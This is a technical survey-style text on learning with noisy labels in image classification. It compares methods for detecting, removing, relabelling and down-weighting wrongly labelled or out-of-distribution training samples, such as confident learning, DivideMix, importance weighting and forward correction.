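Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong for each pair of classes before it selects any suspect samples. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts with cross-validation. It splits the data into parts and checks the labels in each part using a network trained on the other parts, so it never checks a label with a network that could have memorised it.

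The threshold for each class is then the average probability of that class among the samples labelled with it. A sample counts as a confident member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it qualifies for several classes, it counts only as a member of the most probable one.

Suppose 600 pictures are labelled "cat" and 400 are labelled "dog", and the thresholds are 80% for "cat" and 70% for "dog". A picture labelled "cat" with a 72% probability of being a dog counts as a dog. A picture labelled "dog" with a 75% probability of being a cat doesn't count as a cat, because 75% is below the average probability of "cat" that the network gives to pictures labelled "cat". The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

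| Given label | Confident cats | Confident dogs | Estimated true cats | Estimated true dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (600 pictures) | 450 | 50 | 540 | 60 |
| Dog (400 pictures) | 30 | 270 | 40 | 360 |

In each row, 100 pictures reach neither threshold. The method scales the confident counts up to the full size of the row, by 600/500 for "cat" and 400/300 for "dog". This gives an estimate of 60 dogs labelled "cat" and 40 cats labelled "dog", or 10% wrong labels. Dividing the four estimates by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of given and true labels: 54%, 6%, 4% and 36%. One version of the method then removes the 60 pictures labelled "cat" with the lowest probability for "cat", and the 40 labelled "dog" with the lowest probability for "dog".

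Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error exactly if errors depend only on the true class and the predicted probabilities are good enough. Errors made by people usually depend on the picture too. The method also flags labels where classes overlap. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were wrongly labelled "projectile", although a missile is a projectile. The method may miss a lorry labelled "cat", since the table has no column for pictures that are neither cats nor dogs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors that confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 don't match those that people recognise.

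### Disagreement with neighbours

Before a network assigns a class, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. Similar pictures tend to have similar features, so a detector can find each sample's nearest neighbours and flag the sample if many of them have a different label.

This method flags members of rare subgroups, which may have few neighbours of their own class. It misses wrong labels that occur in clusters. If annotators labelled nearly every black cat "dog", most of a black cat's neighbours are labelled "dog" too, and the detector flags the few black cats labelled correctly. Detectors based on loss or margin make the same mistake, because the network learns the pattern early.

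A sample's neighbours add less new information than one might expect. *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* (Albert, Valmadre and colleagues, 2024) compared a neighbour-based detector with a loss-based one and found a correlation above 0.8 between their scores.

### How many errors the detectors find

The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each detector missed in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues. "Paired" errors all go from one class to a single other class. Food-101N contains web pictures of 101 dishes. The detector in the last column averages the network's probabilities over all epochs, then takes the margin.

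| Labels | Wrong labels | Final loss | Confident learning | Average margin (AUM) | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3 | 33.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 33.9 | 37.4 | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers | 40.2% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
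| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 32.3 | 38.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 43.8 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 35.1 |

Margins work better than loss or confident learning in every row, and their advantage is largest when errors are paired. The setup is somewhat unfair to confident learning, which normally determines how many samples to flag. But when the margin of average probabilities flagged the same number of samples as confident learning normally would, it still missed fewer errors on all the image datasets.

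Cross-validation was also less useful than its logic suggests. On CIFAR-10 with paired errors, the average margin missed 19% of errors with cross-validation, up from 8% without it. Pickler and colleagues recommend cross-validation mainly for confident learning. For the other methods, a record of ordinary training is usually better and requires only one training run.

Real errors are much harder to find than simulated ones. The best detector misses about 7% of symmetric errors on CIFAR-10, but 28% of the errors on Clothing1M and 33% on Food-101N, where the best detector averages the probabilities and then takes the loss. Each detector flags exactly as many samples as there are errors, so for every error it misses, it flags a correctly labelled sample. On Clothing1M, 28% of the flagged samples therefore have the right label.

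### Wrong label or no right label

In web data, most bad pictures are open-set, and relabelling can't repair them. It therefore matters whether a suspect is mislabelled or open-set.

A network with a cat class but no lorry class should confidently predict "cat" for a mislabelled picture of a cat and make no confident prediction for a picture of a lorry. In practice, networks are often confident about open-set samples, which are unlike anything in their classes. Albert and colleagues describe earlier methods that use special loss functions, whose values tend to form three groups containing mostly correct, mislabelled and open-set samples respectively. These methods fit three bell curves to the values and assign each sample to the most likely group.

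Albert and colleagues developed a detector that ignores the labels. They first train a network to produce similar features for two augmented views of the same picture and different features for different pictures. Pictures from the dataset's classes form groups, while pictures that resemble nothing else gather on one side, and a flat boundary can separate them from the rest. They place the boundary by using the pictures that an existing detector flags as rough labels. About 100 hand-checked pictures also give a good approximation.

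ImageNet pictures mixed into CIFAR-100 separated clearly from the original ones, but the separation was weaker for real web data, where the wrong pictures tend to resemble the right ones. Features from an earlier layer of the network separated them better. Open-set pictures that resemble each other are still a problem, because they can form a group that looks like a class. The boundary also can't be used to find a dog labelled "cat", because without the labels the picture looks like any other dog. Web data therefore needs a second detector for ordinary label errors.

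### What removal costs

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 samples are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Removing every flagged sample discards 900 bad samples and 450 good ones, so a third of the discarded samples are good. Of the 8,650 that remain, 100 are bad, so the noise rate falls from 10% to 1.2%.

When the data is cleaner, a larger share of the same detector's removals are mistakes. If only 200 of the 10,000 samples are bad, it removes 180 bad samples and 490 good ones, so nearly three quarters of the removals are mistakes. With no bad samples, it would still remove 500 good ones. *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (Rombach, Michau and Fink, 2020) reports such false alarms with a detector that looks for samples with unusual gradients, which flagged samples even in data without added errors.

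On Clothing1M, where about 3,826 of every 10,000 labels are wrong, even the best detector in the benchmark would give a much worse result than in the first example. Removing that many suspect pictures would discard 1,086 with correct labels. Of the 6,174 pictures left, 1,086 would still have wrong labels, a noise rate of 17.6%.

Detectors flag samples that the network finds difficult, and these are often rare. Removing them can therefore do more harm than losing 5% of the good samples at random, which would hardly matter in a large dataset. If half of the 450 good samples flagged in the first example came from a subgroup of 300, that subgroup would lose three quarters of its samples.

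Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), argues that a network may have to fit unusual samples individually to reach the best accuracy. Many datasets contain a long tail of rare kinds, each with only one or two examples, and a learner can't tell from a single example whether it is an error or belongs to a rare kind. Fitting an error does little damage, because few new inputs will resemble it, but fitting the only example of a rare kind is the only way to classify that kind correctly. For example, if 1,000 samples in a dataset of 10,000 are each the only one of their kind, and each kind makes up about one in 10,000 future inputs, these kinds together account for 10% of future inputs. A detector that removes everything unusual would lose accuracy on much of that 10%. The argument is weaker when errors are common, because a single odd sample is then more likely to be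 an error.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to rescue hard but correctly labelled samples by tracking how the network's probabilities change early in training. For a hard picture of a dog labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" may still be low, but it usually rises faster than the probability of any other class. For a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" usually rises faster. The method measures the gap between the probability of the given label and that of each other class, and keeps a sample if a statistical test finds that all the gaps are growing.

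They combined this with a common detector that fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the samples in the low-loss group. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, the loss-based detector alone kept 69% of the correctly labelled samples. The combination kept 82%, with about the same share of wrong labels among the samples it kept. The extra pictures it kept were also more varied, with different designs of clock and different stages of a rocket launch.

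The table shows the effect on test accuracy. The network trained only on the samples that were left.

| CIFAR-100 labels | No removal | Loss-based removal | Loss-based removal with rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 61.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 45.7% | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| Human errors, 40% | 52.8% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Removal helped considerably in all three cases, even though it discarded many good samples. Keeping more of them added another two to four points. The method assumes that the true label is more common than any wrong one, so it wouldn't protect the correctly labelled black cat. It also adds little to more advanced methods on web data, raising DivideMix from 86.5% to 86.8% on Food-101N.

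Samples identified as mislabelled can also be blended with good ones instead of deleted. Rombach and colleagues did this using mixup, combining each mislabelled sample with a good one in roughly equal parts. On a two-class version of MNIST, this kept accuracy at 98% for every noise rate from 10% to 40%, while accuracy with ordinary mixup fell from 97% to 80%. They used the true list of wrong labels, so the result shows how well the method works with perfect detection. They didn't compare it with deletion under the same conditions.

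### Correcting the labels

If people check the suspect samples, false alarms take time but don't remove any data. In the example with 10,000 samples, they would check 1,350, correct 900 and leave 450 unchanged. The dataset keeps its full size and has 100 wrong labels left, or 1%, for 13.5% of the effort of checking everything. This assumes that every bad sample has a correct label and that the checkers always find it. Pickler and colleagues make the same assumption when they interpret the share of missed errors as the noise left after cleaning.

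A network can also correct labels without human help. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), gradually replaces every label with a mixture of the given label and the network's predictions, without dividing the samples into good and bad. For example, if an aeroplane is labelled "bird", the network gives both classes 50%, and the given label has a weight of 0.6, then the new label is 80% bird and 20% aeroplane. The new label becomes more accurate as the network's predictions improve.

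The mixing also blurs labels that were correct, so the network may learn the good samples less thoroughly. To counter this, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues add a loss term that pushes each confident prediction towards a single class. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on simulated and real noise.

Automatic label correction can reinforce its own mistakes. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a fox, it changes the label to "fox", trains on it and becomes even more confident. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found it in DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise. Throughout training, the network's predictions for a large share of the pictures matched neither the given label nor the true one.

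### DivideMix

DivideMix, by Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discards suspect labels but keeps the pictures. It treats them as unlabelled data, from which a network can still learn. This is known as semi-supervised learning. The method works as follows:

1. Two networks with different starting weights train briefly on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each later epoch, each network computes the loss of every sample. The method fits two bell curves to the losses and calculates the probability w that a sample belongs to the low-loss curve.
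3. Samples with a high enough w keep their labels, and the others lose them. Each network trains on the other's division, so that it doesn't simply confirm its own mistakes.
4. For a sample that kept its label, the target is w times the given label plus (1 − w) times the network's prediction. For a sample without a label, the target is the average prediction of both networks. The method then sharpens the targets, for instance from 70% cat and 30% dog to 84% and 16%.
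5. The networks train on mixup blends of pictures from both groups. The loss is cross-entropy for the labelled group and the squared difference between prediction and target for the unlabelled group, multiplied by an adjustable factor.

Wrongly flagging a correctly labelled sample therefore does less harm than it does under removal. A picture of a rare cat that loses its correct label stays in the training set, and the networks may predict that label correctly. An open-set picture also stays, but the networks predict its label from a list that doesn't contain the correct one.

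Pereira and colleagues compared DivideMix with ordinary training and with augmentation alone. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached at any epoch. "Best augmentation alone" is each row's most accurate combination that doesn't include a search for bad labels.

| Dataset and noise | No augmentation | Best augmentation alone | DivideMix | DivideMix with AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
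| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 80% | 41.50% | 65.08% | 93.08% | 94.18% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 28.94% | 49.69% | 74.53% | 76.53% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric, 40% | 30.67% | 49.42% | 60.64% | 65.44% |
| Clothing1M | 70.30% | 71.85% | 74.32% | 75.12% |

On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, DivideMix is 28 points better than the best augmentation, but it trained for longer and used a different variant of the network. The baseline without augmentation is also weak. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists results from earlier papers at the same noise level, with 62.9% for ordinary training, 71.6% for mixup and 93.2% for DivideMix. DivideMix still leads mixup by more than 20 points, which differences in training can't easily explain.

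Wang and colleagues added relabelling to DivideMix. Halfway through training, their method replaces a label whenever the networks are confident enough in a class. They cite a theorem to justify the confidence threshold. Let ρ be the probability that a sample from outside a class receives that class's label. If the probability that a picture has the label "cat" in the noisy data exceeds (1 + ρ)/2, the picture is more likely than not to be a cat. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, ρ is 4.4%, so the threshold is 52%.

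The guarantee applies to the actual frequencies of the noisy labels, which a network can only estimate. It also requires every other class to be equally likely to receive the label by mistake. If annotators labelled most cats "dog", a cat could pass the threshold for "dog".

Relabelling helps a great deal with 90% symmetric noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9% with relabelling, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix and 91.9% for DivideMix with separate weak and strong views. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 48.4%, 31.5% and 41.2%. Relabelling helps little when a dataset already has plenty of correct labels. At 50% noise on CIFAR-10, all three methods scored between 94.6% and 95.6%.

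### Why the advantage shrinks on real errors

On Clothing1M, DivideMix is only 2.5 points better than the best augmentation, or 3.3 points with AutoAugment. The gap is small partly because ordinary training does less badly there, thanks to pretraining, the size of the dataset and a lower noise rate (about 38%, against 72% in the CIFAR-10 experiment).

The errors are also harder to find than simulated ones. DivideMix uses the loss to identify them, which did worse than the margin in the benchmark of detectors. When mislabelled and hard pictures have similar losses, the two bell curves overlap, and the method keeps many wrong labels and discards many right ones.

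The pattern of errors seems to matter even within one dataset, CIFAR-100. With 50% symmetric noise, DivideMix is 25 points ahead of the best augmentation, but with 40% asymmetric noise it is only 11 points ahead. Its accuracy with asymmetric noise also fell from 60.64% at the best epoch to 53.22% at the last, compared with a fall of only 0.2 points with symmetric noise. When a class's mislabelled samples all get the same wrong label, both networks can learn the pattern, so having each network divide the data for the other gives little protection.

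Newer methods do better on web data, though the gains are moderate. A standard test is to train on 66,000 pictures from the first 50 classes of WebVision and measure accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures. Albert and colleagues list 71.4% for mixup, 75.2% for DivideMix and 79.2% for their own method, which uses two networks and starts from features learned without labels. Pan and colleagues reached 78.3% by adding their step for rescuing hard samples to another recent method. Smaller gains are expected here because most of the bad pictures are open-set.

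### Whether perfect detection is enough

A better detector does not always produce a better classifier. Albert and colleagues showed this with a dataset of 50,000 small images. They knew which images were bad because the dataset's makers had replaced between 20% and 80% of the originals with web search results that people had confirmed to be wrong. For each of several detectors, Albert and colleagues removed the images it flagged and trained a network in the ordinary way on the rest.

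| Pictures removed | Accuracy, 20% bad | Accuracy, 80% bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Suspects of a loss-based detector | 59.5% | 45.1% |
| Suspects of a neighbour-based detector | 58.9% | 43.1% |
| Suspects of the boundary method, starting from the loss-based detector | 58.6% | 41.3% |
| Suspects of the boundary method, starting from the neighbour-based detector | 58.0% | 41.7% |
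| Exactly the bad pictures | 60.2% | 46.2% |

According to Albert and colleagues, the boundary method ranked bad pictures above good ones more reliably and found more of the bad ones, but it led to lower accuracy than the detectors it was meant to improve. They found that many of the good pictures it wrongly flagged showed the object on a plain black or white background. Features learned without labels group such pictures by background, whatever the object is, but for a classifier these pictures are some of the clearest examples of their class.

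Removal can waste other useful samples besides the rare and difficult ones. Two detectors with the same number of false alarms can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which good samples they flag. Detection scores don't measure this difference because they count every sample equally.

Because the loss-based detector correctly classifies the plain pictures as good, Albert and colleagues alternated between it and the boundary method each epoch. They tested this in a fuller method that, like DivideMix, still trains on suspect pictures without their labels. With 20% bad pictures, accuracy was 62.3% with the loss-based detector, 63.0% with the boundary method and 64.2% when they alternated. When they discarded the label of every picture that either detector flagged, accuracy was 58.8%, lower than with either detector alone.

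With a perfect list of the bad pictures, the same method scored 64.1%, no better than with alternating. When 80% of the pictures were bad, it scored 50.2% with the perfect list and 49.7% with alternating. More accurate detection could therefore hardly have improved these results.

Even a perfect list of the bad pictures can't replace the data lost by removing them. With 20% bad pictures, perfect removal left 40,000 good ones and gave 60.2% accuracy. With 80%, it left 10,000 and gave 46.2%. The fuller method was about four points better with the same perfect list, partly because it also learned from the suspect samples' pictures and used stronger augmentation, but most of the gap between the two noise levels remained.

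## Giving bad samples less weight

Removing a sample is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A sketch of a cat may still teach a network something about photographs of cats, so giving it a small positive weight could work better than removing it. Choosing that weight requires knowing which samples are bad and how the network performs on clean ones. Researchers disagree about whether such weights affect deep networks at all.

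### The weighted objective

Suppose someone has n target samples and m OOD samples and knows which are which. Training with the alpha-weighted objective minimises

α × (average loss on target samples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on OOD samples)

Setting α = 1 removes the OOD samples. Pooling treats all samples alike, which corresponds to α = n/(n + m), or 0.2 for 100 target samples and 400 OOD ones. With α = 1/2, the two groups have equal influence, so each target sample in this example counts four times as much as each OOD sample.

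The 2010 bound by Ben-David and colleagues covers any α, not just pooling. De Silva and colleagues quote it as

target error ≤ lowest achievable error + 4C√(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + 2(1 − α)d

As before, C reflects the flexibility of the classifier and d the distance between the two distributions. The lowest achievable error does not depend on α. The middle term, which corresponds to the variance, is smallest when every sample counts equally. The last term, which corresponds to the bias, is proportional to the influence of the OOD samples, 1 − α.

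Raising α above its pooled value therefore increases the middle term and reduces the last one. To find the best compromise, let ρ = C/d and set the derivative to zero:

2ρ(α/n − (1 − α)/m) = √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m)

Squaring both sides and solving for α gives

α* = n/(n + m) × (1 + m/√(4ρ²(n + m) − nm))

This formula applies when n is below 4ρ². At n = 4ρ² it gives 1, and for any larger n, leaving out the OOD samples minimizes the bound. The table shows the results for 100 target samples and 400 OOD samples.

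| ρ | Best α | Weight of one target sample relative to one OOD sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 1 | OOD samples ignored |

A large ρ means a flexible classifier or similar distributions, and both are reasons to keep the OOD samples. But the bound is too loose to set α in practice. De Silva and colleagues point out that ρ is hard to estimate and suggest tuning α on validation data.

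The full version of the bound can favour removing good data. Its distance term also includes the lowest total error that a single classifier can have on the two distributions. In the example of two overlapping classes on a line, this total is 62% even when there is no shift, because the best threshold misclassifies 31% of each distribution. For 1,000 target samples and 1,000 additional samples from the same distribution, the full bound with all its constants then gives α = 1 at 95% confidence, which discards the additional samples even though pooling the two sets would be the right choice.

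### The best weight when the answer is known

The example on a line has an exact answer. Δ is again the shift and σ the standard deviation of each class. If the target samples have influence α and the OOD samples have influence 1 − α, the expected squared error of the threshold is

(1 − α)²(Δ² + σ²/m) + α²σ²/n

and it is lowest at

α* = (Δ² + σ²/m)/(Δ² + σ²/m + σ²/n)

This is always below 1, so removal is never quite the best choice. The bound doesn't show this, or the dip under pooling, because it overstates the harm from a small OOD influence.

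With the best weight, the squared error is α* times what it would be after removal. An α* of 0.99 therefore means that the OOD samples reduce the squared error by only 1%. The table gives the squared error for 100 target samples, a shift of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10. In this setting, removal gives a squared error of 1.00.

| OOD samples | Pooled | Equal influence (α = 1/2) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
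| 24 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 1.47 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| no limit | 2.56 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

With the best weight, adding more OOD samples always helps, but by less and less. Giving the OOD and target sets equal total influence works poorly when there are few OOD samples, because each one then gets more weight than a target sample. For a shift of 10, the best α with 200 OOD samples is 0.99, so removing them loses almost nothing.

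The α in these figures differs from the one De Silva and colleagues use in this example. They multiply the sums of the losses, not the averages, by α and 1 − α, so pooling corresponds to α = 1/2 whatever the sizes of the two groups. For 200 OOD samples, the best α is 0.75 when applied to averages and 0.86 when applied to sums. As the number of OOD samples grows without limit, the best α falls to 0.72 for averages but rises to 1 for sums.

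### Networks trained with known OOD samples

De Silva and colleagues also tested weighting the averages on image networks, comparing pooling, α = 1/2 and a tuned α. The target data were either PACS photographs, with pictures in another style as OOD samples, or a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, with another pair as OOD samples. In the main examples, tuning α lowered the target error and prevented the rise that pooling causes when there are many OOD samples.

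Equal influence worked less reliably. The error fell as the number of OOD pictures grew on PACS, but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the PACS pictures may be similar enough to the photographs for a crude weight to be enough. The example on a line supports this. With 100 target samples, equal influence can beat removal only if the shift is below 1.73, however many OOD samples there are.

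The tuned α was very close to 1 but never exactly 1. De Silva and colleagues conclude that properly weighted OOD samples always bring some benefit, even if it is marginal for very different samples. However, for each number of OOD samples, they tried ten values between the previous best α and 1, excluding 1 itself, so the search could not select removal. It also couldn't find an α that fell as OOD samples were added, as it does on the line when α applies to averages. The errors are better evidence of a benefit than the values of α, since networks trained with a tuned α had lower errors than those trained without OOD samples. For very different samples, the gain may not justify the work of tuning.

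Weighting also requires some care with the training batches. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 pictures, so with 100 target pictures and 2,000 OOD pictures, a random batch contains about six target pictures on average. For PACS, with 30 target pictures and batches of 16, nearly half of all random batches would contain no target pictures at the same ratio. If α is close to 1, almost the whole training step then depends on a handful of pictures, or there is nothing to compute it from when the batch has no target pictures.

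De Silva and colleagues solved this by fixing the share of target samples in every batch. They tested shares of 50% and 75% for telling aeroplanes from cars, with ships and trucks as OOD samples. The share made little difference at α = 1/2, but with a tuned α both shares gave lower error than random batches, and 75% gave the lowest. With a fixed share, the network trains on each target picture much more often than on each OOD picture. This makes the training steps less erratic but adds some bias.

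With cropping and flipping, the error fell steadily as OOD samples were added, even at α = 1/2, and tuning α lowered it further. With pooling, the error still rose despite the same augmentation. The example on a line doesn't explain why augmentation and equal influence work so well together, since augmentation there leaves less for OOD samples to contribute. A possible reason is that OOD pictures also teach a real network useful features, which the example's single threshold cannot learn.

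### Why the weights may stop mattering

The main objection to weighting is that its influence on what a deep network learns fades as training goes on, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* A simple model has to make some mistakes on its training set, and the weights determine which ones, whereas a deep network can fit every sample.

The explanation starts from a result for linear networks. Once such a network classifies every training sample correctly, it can always lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its scores. As the scores grow, samples close to the boundary between two classes account for nearly all of the remaining loss. The boundary gradually moves to the maximum-margin position, which is as far as possible from the nearest samples on either side. This position depends on where the samples are, not on their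 weights.

Consider a cat correctly labelled "cat" at position 0 on a line, and a similar cat wrongly labelled "dog" at position 1. The correct sample has 100 times the weight of the wrong one. Let b be the position of the boundary and s the steepness with which the network's score changes along the line. For large scores, cross-entropy is close to an exponential function, so the weighted loss is about

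100 × exp(−s × b) + exp(−s × (1 − b))

which is lowest at

b = 1/2 + ln(100)/(2s)

With s = 10, the boundary is at 0.73, so new cats on 27% of the stretch between the two samples would be classified as dogs. With s = 100, this rises to 48%. As s keeps growing, the boundary approaches the midpoint, where it would be with equal weights. Removing the wrong sample would leave no boundary between the two positions.

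Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they no longer had a clear effect.

Networks trained with different weightings also largely agreed on individual pictures. On average, 82% of them gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but from different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses the majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation. The effect of the weighting faded in the same way when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the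 same thing.

In a further test, 5% of the cats and dogs were given the wrong label. The weights still had little effect by the end of training. These weights were set by class, so wrongly labelled samples had the same weight as the others in their class. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of class weights still fades when some labels are wrong. It doesn't directly measure how well a network resists wrong labels that have been given a low weight, although the theory suggests that the network would eventually fit them too.

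### When the weights keep their effect

The sample weights lose their effect only after long training. With the most extreme weights, BERT took over 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Stopping training early therefore preserves much of the effect.

A penalty on large weights in the network also preserved some of the effect of weighting the samples, probably because the penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which doesn't restrict the scores, didn't preserve the effect. In a residual network, some effect remained after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, but not without it. Byrd and Lipton couldn't fully explain this. They also object that if the effect depends on the penalty, it is unclear how strong the penalty should be to produce the desired weighting.

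Leaving samples out did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the trained network favoured the other class, and giving the smaller class larger weights didn't correct this. This is an argument for removing known bad samples rather than giving them a very low weight if the network will train for a long time.

De Silva and colleagues respond that α clearly affected their networks, perhaps because the training loss approaches zero but never reaches it. This explanation is incomplete, since the loss never reaches zero in the linear theory either. But their small convolutional network uses batch normalisation, and they train with a slight penalty on large weights and with steps that shrink towards the end, so their results are compatible with those of Byrd and Lipton.

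*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) confirms that the weights don't change the final boundary, but also shows how slowly training may approach it. For a linear classifier, the paper's upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to a million, so the weights can affect the result of any training run of realistic length. They also have a lasting effect when a linear classifier can't separate the samples. The theory assumes that all weights are positive, so it doesn't apply to removal.

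Xu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to samples near the decision boundary, which speeds up training. This is risky on a contaminated dataset. A mislabelled image of a cat is on the wrong side of the boundary until the network memorises it, so a method that favours difficult samples would give it extra weight.

A different loss function can make the effect of the weights permanent. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fading of that effect to the exponential shape of cross-entropy at high scores. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly, for example in inverse proportion to the score. In the example with two cats, the weighted loss is then proportional to 100/b + 1/(1 − b), and the boundary settles at 10/11, or 0.91, however steep the scores become. The network still fits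 the wrong label, but it misclassifies only 9% of the stretch between the two samples.

They proved a similar advantage for linear classifiers when one class is much rarer than the other in training but equally common in use. Under their assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least one in eight, while the error with the new loss can fall towards zero. This requires surprisingly large weights. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the rarer one needs a weight of about 1,000 rather than 10. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. The experiments used an imbalanced pair of CIFAR-10 classes and a set of celebrity photographs with misleading correlations, so they don't show how much the loss would help against wrong labels.

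*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the objection to weights that change during training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than samples, trained on squared error. Each sample moves the model in a direction set by its input, and the weight only changes the length of the move. The total movement is therefore a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so training runs that start from the same point and fit all the labels must end at the same point, whatever weights they use.

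They prove that very wide networks behave almost the same way, as long as each sample's weight settles at a value above zero. Their demonstration for the linear case uses only five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, but the proof doesn't depend on it. They also show that regularisation, meaning any restriction on the model such as a penalty on large parameters, helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training set noticeably less well.

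Zhai and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because the labels in their setting are correct and a poor fit is harmful. On a contaminated dataset, a worse fit may be desirable, because a network that fits the correct 90% of the labels but not the mislabelled 10% is better than one that fits them all. Weighting therefore makes most sense together with early stopping or a strong penalty, which let the network learn from the good samples but keep it from fitting the down-weighted ones.

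### Weights for wrong labels

Down-weighting OOD samples requires a list of them, but some methods for label noise calculate the weights from probabilities instead. These methods build on importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each sample's weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from.

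Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao applied this to wrong labels. The inputs are the same in both distributions and only the labels differ, so the weight of a sample with input x and label y is

weight = P(true label is y, given x)/P(recorded label is y, given x)

With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a picture that is certainly a cat has a 60% chance of being labelled "cat" and a 4.4% chance of being labelled "dog". If it is labelled "cat", its weight is 1/0.6, or 1.67, which makes up for the cats that were mislabelled. If it is labelled "dog", its weight is 0. For a blurred picture with a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the weights are 1.62 for "cat" and 1.42 for "dog", so the method still uses either label when the picture is ambiguous.

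With the exact probabilities, the weighted loss on noisy data equals, on average, the loss on clean data. In practice, both the noise rates and the probabilities of the recorded labels have to be estimated. A network that has memorised the training set can't provide useful estimates, because it gives every recorded label a probability of nearly 100%, so wrong labels get high weights. The estimates have to come from an earlier stage of training or from a network trained on other parts of the data, as in confident learning.

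Forward correction, a related method, reduces the pull of suspicious labels without calculating explicit weights. It uses a transition matrix, a table of the probability that a sample of class j receives the label k. If the network gives class j a probability pⱼ and the table gives T(j, k), the loss for a sample labelled k is

−log Σⱼ pⱼ T(j, k)

The network predicts the true class, and the table converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat 98% for "cat" and 2% for "dog", but the label is "dog". With ordinary cross-entropy, this label pulls down the score for "cat" with a strength of 0.98. With forward correction and 40% symmetric noise, the strength is only 0.20, because a labelling error plausibly explains the mismatch. If the network gives "cat" 99.9%, the strength drops to 0.01. Forward correction barely weakens the pull of correct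 labels.

Even with an exact table, the network can still memorise wrong labels. The protection depends on the network's own predictions, so once features of one particular picture have moved its prediction towards the wrong label "dog", it treats that label as correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, 2026) measured the damage by training networks with the exact table for 200 epochs. The results table shows the test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

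| Noise | Forward correction, full training | With early stopping | With early stopping and mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 80% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 40% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 57.1% |

Early stopping helps in every row, and it helps most at 80% noise. Choosing when to stop required clean data. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures to pick a stopping point at one noise level, then used the same point at all the other noise levels.

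Their own method uses the table to calculate which true class best explains each label. If that class differs from the label, an extra loss term pushes the network's scores towards it. The push is strong if the class is far ahead of the runner-up and weak if the two are nearly tied. The method beat full training with forward correction by 2.5 to 7.0 percentage points, and early stopping with mixup by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

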